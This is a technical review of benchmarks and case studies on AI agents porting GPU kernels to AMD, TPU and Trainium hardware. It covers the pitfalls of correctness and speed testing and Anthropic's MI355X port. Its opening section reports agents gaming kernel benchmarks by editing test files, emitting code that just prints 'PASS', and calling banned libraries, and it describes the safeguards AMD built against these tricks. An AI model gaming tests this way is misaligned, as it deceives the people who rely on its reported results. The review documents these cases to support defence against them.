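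AMD has had to build many defences into its tools to stop AI agents from cheating. Shan and colleagues examined the company's open repositories in July 2026 and concluded that generating a kernel is easier than trusting its measured speed. GEAK has a mode that removes an agent's edits to the test files. Apex, a tool that turns records of agents' work into training data, checks for code that just prints "PASS". It also bans certain libraries, so an agent asked to improve a Triton kernel cannot call a ready-made kernel from hipBLASLt instead.

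One of the problems was in GEAK itself, which had been silently scoring the original kernel instead of the agent's patch. A wrong patch could pass because the test never ran it. In five other tasks, the test program imported its timer or other test functions from the file the agent was editing. *Move measurement out of kernel.py into the harness for 5 tasks*, by sdubagun-amd, proposed moving these functions to where the agent could not edit them.

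Some errors survive all these precautions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 review the code of 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and run faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and at least four were real exploits. Claude alone flagged eight more, which contained wrong algebra but gave answers within the tolerance, so counting only the kernels that both models flag misses real errors.

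A slow baseline can mislead as much as a faulty kernel. GPT-5.5's kernels appeared to run 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. With TF32 turned on for PyTorch and the hidden tests in place, the figure fell to 0.88, which means the kernels were slower than the code they replaced. The model had five separate attempts at each task and no feedback, so a full porting loop would probably do better.

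### Kernels from real workloads

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on operations that Alibaba's servers run for customers. The researchers recorded inference on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators and built a benchmark, Atrex-Bench, from 30 operators and 440 input shapes. The agents had to write kernels for a non-NVIDIA chip, which the paper does not name, in FlyDSL, a language that hardly appears in models' training data. Most of the production kernels used for comparison on that chip came from AITER, AMD's kernel library. To keep agents from looking up the answers, the researchers hid the production kernels' names and the performance limits used in scoring.

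The best agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, passed the correctness test on 92% and 91% of shapes respectively, averaged over the operators. The test allowed a difference of 0.01 plus 5% of the reference value, so a kernel whose outputs were all 5% too large would have passed. That tolerance may be acceptable for some low-precision inference, but passing gives little assurance that a kernel is accurate enough for training.

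An agent could also get correct results without writing the whole kernel itself. Qwen3.7-Max's code passed on 85% of shapes but spent only 44% of its running time in FlyDSL code. Much of the rest was spent in PyTorch operators and ready-made AITER kernels.

Most of the failures after compilation gave no error message. Across six agents, 683 attempts failed, and of the 318 that compiled, 257 returned an array with the right shape and number format but the wrong values. The hardest operators combined 8-bit arithmetic with a second operation, such as routing data between parts of a model.

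Speed was the larger obstacle to using these kernels in production. Yang and colleagues scored each kernel as a fraction of the chip's theoretical limit and weighted the scores by each operator's share of GPU time on Alibaba's servers. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 10.7%. On the typical operator, Opus 4.7's kernel ran at 0.99 times the speed of the production kernel, but the model did poorly on the heavy matrix operations that take most of the time, so its weighted score was only 5.9%.

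Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max did much better with a workflow that gave them a loop of profiling and revision, a library of reference kernels, and notes on the hardware. Both models then beat the production kernels on three operators, by 6% to 31%. The comparison used one shape per operator and a single timed run, so it shows that agents can reach production speed on chosen kernels, but not that they do so across a whole workload.

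### Errors that appear only in whole models

A kernel that passes its own tests can still fail inside a model, where it shares memory with other kernels and receives inputs its tests didn't cover. Shan and colleagues found several such faults by running GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, on AMD GPUs. They used mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many smaller networks.

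In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote fluent text but scored 0 because an AITER kernel summed results in a buffer without first clearing it. Leftover values in the buffer were added to the sum. A kernel with this fault can pass when tested in isolation, because freshly allocated memory often contains zeros. Filling the memory with obviously wrong numbers before each test would expose the fault.

AMD fixed the buffer in June 2026, but a smaller fault remained in July. With 64 requests running at once, the model scored about 80%, compared with about 94% at every other level tested. A laboratory that tested only 32 and 128 requests at once would have missed the drop. AMD attributed it to rare numerical cases in the kernels that convert numbers to low-precision formats, and declined to prioritize a fix. Shan and colleagues trace the first fault to AMD's library and the second to AMD's software more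 broadly. They do not say who wrote the code, and there is no evidence that an agent wrote the code behind either fault.

Errors can also come from combining two operations that each work correctly. Developers of the inference framework SGLang (2026) added a faster way to sum results across chips, but disabled the old sum for only one family of models. Other models therefore summed the results twice. Because every chip already held the total, the second sum multiplied it by the number of chips. The GSM8K score fell from 95% to 1% or less, and rose to 98% after the repair. Testing each sum separately would not have revealed the error. The description of the repair does not attribute the faulty change to an agent.

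Anthropic, which serves Claude on three makers' chips, had a less obvious failure in August 2025, when three separate faults reduced the quality of answers at the same time. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes one to requests that went to the wrong servers, which affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The second was a wrong setting on TPU servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

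The third error involved Google's XLA compiler. To choose the next word, Claude computes a probability for each candidate and samples from the most likely ones. The model computed these probabilities in bf16, but the compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits. Different operations could then rank different words as the most likely, and the most likely word was sometimes missing from the words Claude sampled from.

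In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for missing words. In August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing that it had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely words, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to the exact method and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits, accepting a slight loss of speed. The faulty code was partly Anthropic's and partly in Google's compiler, and the postmortem attributes none of it to an agent.

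Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem because they were not sensitive enough and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Chance also limits what a benchmark can detect. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 94% can vary by about 0.7 points by chance, which is enough to obscure a one-point fall but not a fall to 80%. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably, and it runs them continuously on the systems that serve customers. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the developer Mike Hearn criticises the published test for the compiler bug because it only prints the outputs. The test has no expected answer to compare them with, so it cannot fail.

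### What training adds

Atrex-Bench and KernelBench-Verified cover only inference. In training, a wrong gradient changes the weights, and every later step starts from those weights. A laboratory therefore needs several further checks:

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel outputs against the original | They agree on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and errors within the tolerance |
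| Gradients against small changes in the weights | The backward pass fits the forward pass | Whether the forward pass is right |
| One full step on both chips | Loss, gradients and new weights agree for one batch | Errors that build up over many steps |
| Loss curves from long runs | The port learns about as well on this model | Other models, and gaps smaller than the spread between seeds |
| Benchmarks on the trained model | No large loss of ability on these tasks | Small losses, other tasks and other batch sizes |

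A gradient check uses the definition of a gradient. It raises one weight *w* by a small amount *h*, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

$$\text{gradient} \approx \frac{L(w+h) - L(w-h)}{2h}$$

If the loss is *w*³ and *w* is 2, the backward pass should return 12. With *h* at 0.01, the formula gives 12.0001. The check needs high precision, because in a 16-bit format the two losses may round to the same number. Checking every weight in a large model would also be too slow, so engineers check small versions of each operation.

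Engineers can check the whole model by loading the same weights and data on both chips and comparing the gradients layer by layer. The backward pass starts from the last layer, so the search for a fault can start at the layer nearest the output where the gradients differ. This comparison can find errors that don't show up in the loss curve. For example, Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. If a port doubles every gradient, the division almost cancels the error and training looks normal. The fault might surface only when a researcher switches to another optimiser.

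Small errors can add up to a large one if they are all in the same direction. Suppose a weight is 1 and each step should add 0.001. In bf16 the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so the chip rounds 1.001 back to 1. After 1,000 steps the weight should be 2, but it is still 1. The error in each step is 0.001, so a check of each step with a tolerance of 0.01 would pass. Training programs commonly avoid this problem by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, and a port has to preserve that copy.

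Random rounding errors do much less damage than errors that all go in the same direction. Over 10,000 steps, independent random errors typically add up to about 100 times a single error, while errors in one direction add up to 10,000 times. Real training is more complicated because later gradients can correct some earlier errors. A test should still report the average signed error as well as the largest error, because an average that stays clearly above or below zero over many inputs suggests a bias.

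Comparing loss curves tests the whole port at once. The laboratory trains the same model on both chips, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. It should save the starting weights and copy them over, since the same random seed can produce different numbers on different chips. The two curves should agree closely at first. Later they drift apart even if the port is correct, because training amplifies small rounding differences.

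The laboratory needs to know how much the original code's final loss varies between runs before it can judge a gap between the original and the port. Suppose five runs on the old chip, with different seeds, end at losses of 2.497, 2.499, 2.500, 2.502 and 2.504. Their average is 2.500 and their standard deviation is about 0.003. A port that ends at 2.512 is about four standard deviations worse and probably has a fault. A port that ends at 2.503 is within the normal spread, but a single run cannot rule out a small loss of quality. Several runs on the new chip would give a better answer but take more computing time.

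Short test runs can also miss errors. A bias that is invisible after 1,000 steps may show after 100,000, and some faults appear only with batch sizes or numbers of chips that these tests never use. A change to the compiler, the kernels or the number format can also bring back an old error, as happened at Anthropic, so the laboratory has to repeat at least the quicker checks after each change.

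## Results on AMD GPUs, from single kernels to whole models

The most careful measurements of agents on AMD GPUs cover single kernels. For whole models, the evidence is mostly short accounts in which companies and developers describe their own work and give little detail about speed or correctness.

### Coding agents on 196 kernel tasks

*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AMD, tested three general coding agents on AMD's MI300X: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor Agent. Pairing these agents with different language models gave eight combinations, each of which attempted all 196 tasks three times in April 2026. The agents had an hour per task and could compile, test and profile any number of times. The researchers prompted them to write up to three versions of each kernel. A program separate from the agents then tested and timed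 the result.

In two of the three groups of tasks, the agent speeds up a kernel that already runs on AMD hardware. In the third, it gets only PyTorch code and has to write a HIP kernel from scratch. No task starts from CUDA code. The third group is the closest to a port, because a laboratory also has no kernel source code to translate when NVIDIA distributes a kernel only in compiled form.

| Task | Tasks | Speed compared with | Highest mean speedup | Geometric mean of the same agent | Still correct on unseen shapes |
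|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a HIP kernel | 24 | The HIP kernel supplied | 6.69 (Claude Code, Opus 4.6) | 3.31 | 94–100% |
| Improve a Triton kernel | 148 | The Triton kernel supplied | 2.13 (Cursor, Opus 4.7) | 1.31 | 91–99% |
| Write a HIP kernel from PyTorch | 24 | PyTorch running one operation at a time | 6.89 (Cursor, Opus 4.6) | 4.49 | 60–90% |

The large speedups come from the groups with the weakest starting points. Younesian and colleagues wrote the HIP group's original kernels with a language model's help, then reviewed them by hand. A 6.69x speedup over such a kernel is useful, but it doesn't mean the agent would beat a kernel that AMD's engineers had tuned.

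PyTorch is also a slow baseline when it runs one operation at a time. Suppose a model adds a bias to an array, scales the result and replaces negative values with zero. PyTorch reads the array from memory and writes it back for each operation, six transfers in all. A fused kernel needs only one read and one write, so if memory is the bottleneck, the fused kernel runs three times as fast without any clever programming. PyTorch's own compiler can fuse such operations automatically, so a laboratory that already compiles its models would gain less than these figures suggest.

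The Triton results are a better guide to code that people already use, because 118 of the 148 kernels come from vLLM. Triton's compiler handles many low-level details, so agents mostly adjusted settings such as block sizes. No combination doubled the speed of more than about a tenth of the kernels.

Even the mean of 2.13 is misleadingly high, because a few very large speedups raise it. For the same agent, the speedup was below 1.45 for three-quarters of the kernels and below 1.95 for nine in ten. If an agent makes nine kernels 1.1 times as fast and a tenth kernel 12 times as fast, for example, the mean speedup is 2.19, and the geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values, is 1.40. But if each kernel originally took one second, the total time falls from 10 seconds to about 8.3, so the whole program runs only 1.21 times as fast.

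An abridged log of one Claude Code session shows the steps behind a typical gain. The agent was optimizing a Triton kernel for a mixture-of-experts model. It enlarged two block sizes, and one of the five correctness tests failed. It then reversed one of the changes and adjusted how the kernel handles block edges, and the kernel passed all five tests. Next it tried fetching data ahead of time, which needed more on-chip memory than the chip has, so it made the blocks smaller. The final kernel was 1.23 times as fast as the original.

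Results depended on the agent as well as the model. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code averaged a 6.69x speedup on the HIP kernels and Cursor averaged 4.62x, although Cursor ran the model at a different setting. Some failures had little to do with GPU programming. When GPT-5.4 wrote HIP kernels from PyTorch in Cursor, about 30% of its attempts failed to compile, mainly because it omitted or garbled the short code that lets Python call the kernel.

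### Kernels that work only on the shapes they were tested on

Almost all the kernels were correct on the input shapes that the agents could see. To test them on other shapes, Younesian and colleagues had a model generate eight new input configurations for each task. Some were larger or smaller, some had awkward dimensions such as 37 or 4,003, and some came from real transformer models. They then counted how often the agent's kernel was correct on the configurations that the original code handled correctly.

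Kernels that agents had improved nearly always passed, but only 60% to 90% of those they had written from scratch did, depending on the agent and model. Failures usually came from a limit that the agent had copied from the test shapes. One kernel for a feed-forward layer ran 9.6 times as fast as PyTorch, but it had room for only 32 rows and stopped with an error when given 64. The HIP group had a few such cases too. Claude Code made one loss function 28.9 times as fast, but the new kernel accepted at most 32 channels and failed on 37.

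Failures are harder to diagnose when they produce no error message. A Triton kernel that Claude Code had improved ran normally on a new shape but returned values that differed from the reference by as much as 4.70.

A company that trains one large model with a fixed batch size and text length could accept a kernel with a fixed limit. But research experiments often change the layer width, batch size or text length, so a port for research needs tests on many more shapes than the current model uses, or a rule that sends unfamiliar shapes to a slower, general kernel. The agents in this test had already seen several shapes per task, so a handful of examples is not enough to prevent such limits.

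The tasks also provide little evidence about training. vLLM only runs trained models, and just one of the 30 other Triton kernels is labelled as a backward pass. Some tolerances are too loose for training. For example, one mixture-of-experts task allows a difference of 0.05 plus 5% of the reference value.

In July 2026 Younesian and colleagues compared six combinations of agent and model on a subset of 44 tasks, this time including GEAK V3. With Opus 4.6, GEAK V3 made 20 HIP kernels 9.04 times as fast on average, compared with 6.08 times for Claude Code and 5.03 times for Cursor using the same model. GEAK V3 runs agents in parallel, so it can try more ideas within the same hour. AMD built both the benchmark and GEAK V3, and Younesian and colleagues note that the agent's design makes it a different kind of system from the others.

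Four of the 44 tasks required changes inside the full codebase of rocPRIM, AMD's library of basic parallel operations. GEAK V3 again did best, but its average speedup was only 1.20 times. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the pattern in the Triton group, where agents gained much less on code that specialists maintain.

### Small models trained for AMD kernels

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that beat GPT-5 at writing HIP kernels from PyTorch but still failed on most tasks. One reason for training it was that a laboratory could run a small model on its own GPUs, so it wouldn't have to pay for thousands of calls to a large commercial model or send another company code it may not want to share.

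The model did much better when it had a working kernel to improve. On 100 HIP kernels kept out of the training data, Liu and colleagues found that training raised the share of correct results from 18% to 84%, close to GPT-5's 87%. The speed gains were small. The trained model's ten best kernels were on average 1.14 times as fast as the originals, and GPT-5's were 1.32 times as fast.

Even GPT-5's figure is far below the 6.69 times that Claude Code reached on HIP kernels in AgentKernelArena. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in method probably explains much of the gap. GPT-5 had one attempt at each kernel, while Claude Code used a newer model and had an hour to measure and revise.

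The small model trained on checked examples got 42% of 31 Triton kernels for AMD GPUs right with three rounds of feedback, compared with 35% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet's correct kernels were faster, at 1.82 times the baseline speed compared with 1.61. The training therefore improved correctness more than speed.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes a similar experiment, for which AMD supplied the computing time. The group used agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash to create 500 PyTorch tasks and write HIP kernels for them, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on the kernels that worked. It then trained the model further with reinforcement learning. The model wrote four kernels per task, and the group tested them on MI350X GPUs. Each correct kernel earned a reward, which increased with the kernel's speed up to three times PyTorch's. If a kernel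 failed, the model received the error message and could try up to three more times.

The clearest improvement was on KernelBench's middle level, where each task is a short chain of operations. After learning from examples, the model solved 13% of these tasks, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60%. About 60% of the correct kernels at this level matched PyTorch's speed, but none was much faster.

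The model had learned to favor low-risk optimizations. In one task, a convolution is followed by several quick steps, such as adding a bias and limiting the values to a range. The model left the convolution to PyTorch and fused only the quick steps. If the convolution takes 90% of the time, fusing the rest can make the program at most 1.11 times as fast. Leaving the slowest operation to a library can suit a port, but it doesn't help when that operation's kernel is missing or slow.

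The model still did poorly on whole networks. In at least nine tasks, it created new random weights instead of using the ones provided, so its output could not match the reference. In an image classification network, it left out the learned layer that prepares the pieces of the image for the rest of the network. More knowledge of AMD's chips would not fix these errors, because they come from misunderstanding the program.

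### The same agents on different chips

Triton is portable, but an agent may not write it equally well for every chip. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had agents write Triton kernels for the same 110 PyTorch operators on six platforms: one from NVIDIA, three from the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two that are anonymous. The named platforms do not include AMD, but the results show how well an agent's success on NVIDIA hardware predicts its success elsewhere.

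| Platform | Claude Code with Opus 4.6, correct | Speed relative to the platform's own operators | AutoKernel with GLM-5.0, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 92% | 0.86 | 87% |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% |

Claude Code got most operators right on every platform tested. AutoKernel, an agent designed specifically for kernels, fell from 87% of operators correct on NVIDIA to 25% on Iluvatar CoreX when it used the model GLM-5.0, so a laboratory that chose its agent by NVIDIA results alone could choose badly. On Platform A, Claude Code's kernels were nearly as accurate as on NVIDIA but ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the platform's own operators. The speed figures cover only the operators that the agent solved on each platform, so small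 differences in speed mean little.

Claude Code also needed more tokens and time on the other platforms. On NVIDIA, it used 84 million tokens and took nine hours for the 110 operators. On the others, it used 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens and took 1.7 to 2 times as long. Platform A required the most tokens per correct operator, about 1.8 million, compared with 0.8 million on NVIDIA.

Much of the extra effort went into the unfamiliar compilers. The Moore Threads compiler rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers, an error that appears 288 times in the agents' records. The Iluvatar CoreX compiler sometimes hung or crashed. Once a laboratory had discovered the rule about integers, it could add it to the agent's notes, but it could do little about a compiler crash except wait for the maker to fix it.

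Matrix multiplication remained hard even on NVIDIA hardware. Zang and colleagues also asked the agents to reproduce 50 routines from cuBLAS. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reproduced 94% of them correctly, but its kernels ran at about half the speed of cuBLAS. Porting to AMD requires the same kind of work wherever AMD's own library is slow.

The experiment also supports Sereda and colleagues' suspicion that a model gets stuck when it keeps repairing its own answer. Zang and colleagues compared Claude Code, which decides what to test and when to start again, with a simple loop that returns each error message to the model. Claude Code solved 87% of 210 operators on the A100, 27 percentage points more than the loop. When the loop failed to solve an operator, its successive attempts were often almost the same code.

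### A CUDA backend in 30 minutes

In January 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had ported a program's CUDA backend, the part that runs calculations on NVIDIA GPUs, to ROCm in about 30 minutes. The port covered more than a single kernel but less than a training stack.

Critics objected that such a translation leaves out the hardest work. Fast kernels depend on details such as the sizes of a chip's caches, and a larger codebase has many more connections between files that a port can break. Half an hour is believable for a translation that runs, since HIPIFY already automates much of the renaming. Tuning takes longer. Sitaraman's agent needed four working days for a single kernel. The 30-minute figure measures how quickly an agent can produce a first version, which a laboratory would still need to test and tune.

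### Claude on the MI355X

Anthropic's work on AMD's MI355X is the most prominent example of an agent porting a leading lab's own model. Anthropic has described the work twice, and the accounts differ in scope.

Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, gave the earlier account at an AMD event in July 2026. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*, one engineer connected a rack of MI355X GPUs to Claude and told it to get the machine running. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Shan and colleagues' study of AMD's software, reports that Brown used Claude over a weekend to get Anthropic's internal inference stack running. This stack is the software that runs Claude for its users. The two reports are consistent if Brown was the engineer.

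The later account comes from Anthropic's presentation to investors before its shares went on sale in November. According to 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), a Chinese news report on the presentation, Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to reach usable performance. Anthropic compared this time with the 6 to 12 months the traditional approach takes. Claude ported or wrote nearly 100% of the kernels with little human help.

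A note in the investor presentation limits the claim to prompt processing for one Anthropic model. Downing (2026) describes the same limit in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*. Both accounts concern a few days of work on the MI355X, so they probably describe the same project. If so, the presentation is more precise, and the work covered less than the phrase "inference stack" suggests.

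A model answers a request in two stages. During the first, called prompt processing, it reads the whole prompt at once. It then writes its answer one token at a time. The two stages make different demands on a chip. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters in a 16-bit format might run on a single chip like AMD's MI350X, which can do 2,300 trillion operations per second and read 8 terabytes of memory per second. Each token needs about two operations per parameter.

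Processing a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 2,000 trillion operations, or about 0.9 seconds at the chip's peak rate. The chip can use each weight it reads for many tokens, so arithmetic speed is the main limit. When the model writes an answer for one user, the chip has to read all 200 gigabytes of weights for every token. Each reading takes 25 milliseconds, so the chip can write at most 40 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is. Serving many users at once lets them share each reading of the weights, but the kernels for writing still have to be tuned for different conditions, so a fast port of prompt processing leaves a good part of inference unfinished.

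Prompt processing resembles the forward pass, which is only about a third of the arithmetic in training. Training also needs a backward pass, gradient exchange and an optimiser, and Anthropic has not said that Claude ported any of these.

The three days and the 6 to 12 months also cover different amounts of work. The three days covered one stage of one model, while 快科技 describes the traditional process as bringing a new chip platform into use, which usually takes dozens of engineers several months. Dividing one time by the other therefore doesn't show that Claude made the work 60 to 120 times as fast.

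Several facts that would help to judge the port are missing from the public accounts:

- **Speed.** Anthropic has called the performance usable but has not published the port's utilisation or its throughput.
- **Comparison chips.** There is no figure for the same model on NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs or Trainium, so outsiders cannot work out how many MI355X GPUs would replace one of those chips.
- **Human help.** "Little" could mean a few instructions or several hours of work by an expert who already knew the code. It is also unclear how much preparation came before the three days.
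- **Correctness.** Anthropic has not described the tests that the port passed, or said whether it went on to serve customers.
- **Cost.** The number of agents, tokens and GPUs that the work used is unknown.

Outsiders can make some of these comparisons for public models. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduces an open benchmark that measures how AMD and NVIDIA chips, including the MI355X and B200, handle long coding sessions. Comparable figures for Claude would show whether "usable" means close to NVIDIA's performance or far below it.

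Anthropic also stood to gain from both accounts when they were given. Brown spoke at the event where AMD was promoting a contract to supply Anthropic with up to two gigawatts of GPUs, and AMD had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company. The later figure was part of a sale of shares in Anthropic, whose main product is Claude. This is a reason to read the note about the claim's scope closely, though it doesn't make the claim false.

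The claim is still plausible. Claude already ran on three other kinds of chip, so Anthropic probably had reference outputs and tests that an agent could use from the start. HIP's similarity to CUDA also helps. Another advantage, according to SemiAnalysis, is that AMD publishes the source code of its compiler and most of its kernels. An agent can read that code to find out why a kernel is slow or fails to compile, and can adapt an existing kernel instead of writing one from scratch. It can't do this with the NVIDIA kernels that come only in compiled form.

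The kernels from those three days may not be useful for long, because the new contract is for the MI455X, which needs separate kernels. Repeating the port for each generation of chips is little work if it really takes days, but a lot if the three days were only the start of months of tuning.

AMD says it and Anthropic have begun a multi-year collaboration in which they will use Claude to optimise programs for AMD's GPUs and speed up AMD's software development. Improvements to AMD's shared libraries would also help other laboratories, while kernels for Claude would mainly help Anthropic.

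AMD's Hyperloom system increased the number of tokens a whole model produced per second by 38% in an internal demonstration, NAND Research reports. Sereda and colleagues gained 2.1% from new kernels alone, but Hyperloom can also change settings across the whole program, and a program that is badly tuned at the start has more room for improvement.

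## Kernels and compilers for TPUs, Trainium and in-house chips

An agent porting code to AMD's GPUs can start from the CUDA code and keep most of its structure. For a TPU, Trainium or a company's own chip, the agent has to plan how data moves from scratch, in a language with few examples in the model's training data. A new in-house chip also lacks hundreds of the operators that PyTorch programs need.

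### Tile size, placement and overlap

On a GPU, caches and switching between thread groups handle part of the data movement. On a TPU or Trainium, the kernel's author or the compiler must choose the tile size, what to keep in on-chip memory, and when to start each transfer so that it overlaps with arithmetic. GPU programmers choose tile sizes too, but the caches can partly compensate for a poor choice.

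Multiplying a 4,096 × 8,192 matrix by an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix in bf16 takes about 550 billion operations. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses this size in tests on Google's TPU v6e. It gives the chip's peak as 918 TFLOP/s, its memory bandwidth as 1,640 gigabytes a second and its on-chip memory as 128 mebibytes (MiB). At the peak rate, the multiplication would take 0.60 milliseconds.

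The kernel computes the output one tile at a time. For each tile, it reads the matching rows of the first matrix and columns of the second, so it rereads the same numbers more often when tiles are smaller. With tiles of 256 by 256, the size of the chip's matrix unit, the kernel reads the first matrix 32 times and the second 16 times.

| Output tile | Data moved | Transfer time | On-chip memory for 32-bit sums |
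|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 4.36 GB | 2.66 ms | 0.25 MiB |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1.14 GB | 0.70 ms | 4 MiB |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 0.60 GB | 0.37 ms | 16 MiB |
| 4,096 × 8,192 (the whole output) | 0.27 GB | 0.16 ms | 128 MiB |

With the smallest tile, the matrix unit would run less than a quarter of the time. With a 2,048 by 2,048 tile, the transfers take less time than the arithmetic. Using a single tile for the whole output would require moving the least data, but its running sums would fill the on-chip memory and leave no room for the inputs.

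The 2,048 tile works only if the sums stay on the chip. If a kernel split the shared dimension of 8,192 into 16 slices, sending the sums to main memory after each slice and fetching them again for the next would move about 4 GB more data and take roughly 2.5 milliseconds longer. The inputs for one slice take another 4 MiB. With a second 4 MiB set aside, the kernel can fetch the next slice while it multiplies the current one, so the whole operation can take close to 0.60 milliseconds, compared with 0.97 milliseconds if transfers and arithmetic took turns.

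This plan would fail on Trainium, where the memory that collects the results of matrix multiplications holds only 2 MiB. A Trainium kernel must also assign each operation to an engine. Each core has one engine for matrix multiplication and two for other arithmetic, all running at the same time, and a kernel is slow if one engine is overloaded while the others are idle.

### What JAXBench measures

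JAXBench is a set of 50 tasks in which an agent must write a Pallas kernel that runs faster than the code from Google's XLA compiler. Seventeen are operators from MaxText, Google's open library for training language models, and include several kinds of attention. The other 33 come from the middle level of KernelBench. Tschand and colleagues had Gemini translate these from PyTorch to JAX and checked that the outputs agreed. They then enlarged the inputs until XLA's version reached at least 60% of the chip's peak. On small inputs, an agent can get a large speedup just by removing overhead, but that speedup is a poor guide to performance at the sizes used in training.

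The benchmark confirms that Pallas is hard for language models. Tschand and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash 144 attempts at each of 50 tasks, in chains where the model saw the errors and timings from its previous attempt. It solved 32 tasks, but only 5.8% of its attempts were correct. Almost all the failures came from inventing Pallas functions or misusing real ones. The error messages omitted some of the broken rules, such as the requirement that blocks fit multiples of 8 and 128, so the model couldn't use them to fix those mistakes.

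When the prompt also included a summary of the chip, a Pallas reference, examples and a list of rules, 37.3% of attempts were correct and the model solved 48 tasks. Tschand and colleagues conclude that documentation matters more than model size. Their results support this for correctness, but not clearly for speed. On the five kernels they gave to both models, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an average speedup of 2.43 times without documentation, while the smaller model reached 1.59 times with it.

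An earlier benchmark, MultiKernelBench, sets tasks in CUDA, Pallas and AscendC, the language for Huawei's Ascend chips. Tschand and colleagues report that the best model solved only 8.4–10.5% of the Pallas tasks on the first attempt.

### MaxKernel

Google's MaxKernel is a more complete porting system for TPUs. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MaxKernel*, describe a shared set of sub-agents that plan a kernel, write it and repair compilation errors, create and run tests, try different tile sizes, and read the profile. Three modes use these sub-agents in different ways:

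- **Human in the loop.** One sub-agent does its job and stops. An engineer reads the plan or the code, corrects it if necessary, and chooses which sub-agent runs next.
- **Auto.** The system writes its tests first and freezes them. It then repeats the whole cycle without help, from a plan to a profile, and uses each profile in the next plan. If a kernel won't compile or gives wrong values, the system returns to planning. At the end it restores the fastest correct version.
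- **Search.** Many Auto sessions run at once. In parallel search, five sessions work independently for five rounds each, and the system keeps the fastest kernel. In beam search, the system keeps the three best kernels at each stage, tries two new directions from each, and drops the rest.

The sub-agents can look up documentation on Pallas, XLA and the chip's memory. Wang and colleagues left hand-tuned kernels out of this collection, because they wanted to see what the agents could work out for themselves. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on JAXBench, the results were:

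| Method | Tasks correct, of 50 | Faster than XLA | Geometric mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate attempts, no feedback | 10 | 6 | 1.08 |
| Auto, median of five runs | 48 | 22 | 1.39 |
| Beam search | 50 | 31 | 1.48 |
| Parallel search | 50 | 34 | 1.62 |

The averages treat any kernel slower than XLA's as equally fast, which is fair if a lab can use XLA's version instead. Even parallel search failed to beat XLA on 16 tasks, and it gained only 3% on plain matrix multiplication. A TPU port therefore needs custom kernels for some operations and can leave the rest to the compiler.

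Beam search did worse than parallel search because it gave each new idea only two rounds. A large change to a Pallas kernel may need several rounds of repair before it compiles, and beam search can discard it before then.

Experts had already written Pallas kernels for eight of the tasks. On these tasks, the kernels found by parallel search averaged 2.69 times XLA's speed, and the experts' kernels averaged 2.43 times. The agents' kernel was much faster than the experts' on one form of attention used in serving (6.74 times XLA's speed against 2.41) and much slower on a related form (1.42 against 4.65).

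These speedups depend heavily on how long the compiler's code takes to run, which differs between the two papers, so running times in milliseconds are a safer guide here than ratios. For sparse attention, Tschand and colleagues measured XLA's code at 5.95 milliseconds, and Wang and colleagues measured it at 16.56. The expert kernel took almost the same time in both papers, just under 7 milliseconds, so it was slower than XLA's code in the first and 2.45 times as fast in the second. MaxKernel's kernel took about 3.3 milliseconds, which is 5.03 times as fast as XLA's slower time but only 1.8 times as fast as its faster one.

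Most tasks allow a kernel's output to differ from the reference value by up to 0.01 plus 1% of that value. Wang and colleagues relaxed this to 0.1 plus 10% for two kinds of feed-forward layer, including the mixture-of-experts one. Feed-forward layers do much of the arithmetic in a language model, so a laboratory would want a far stricter test before training with such a kernel.

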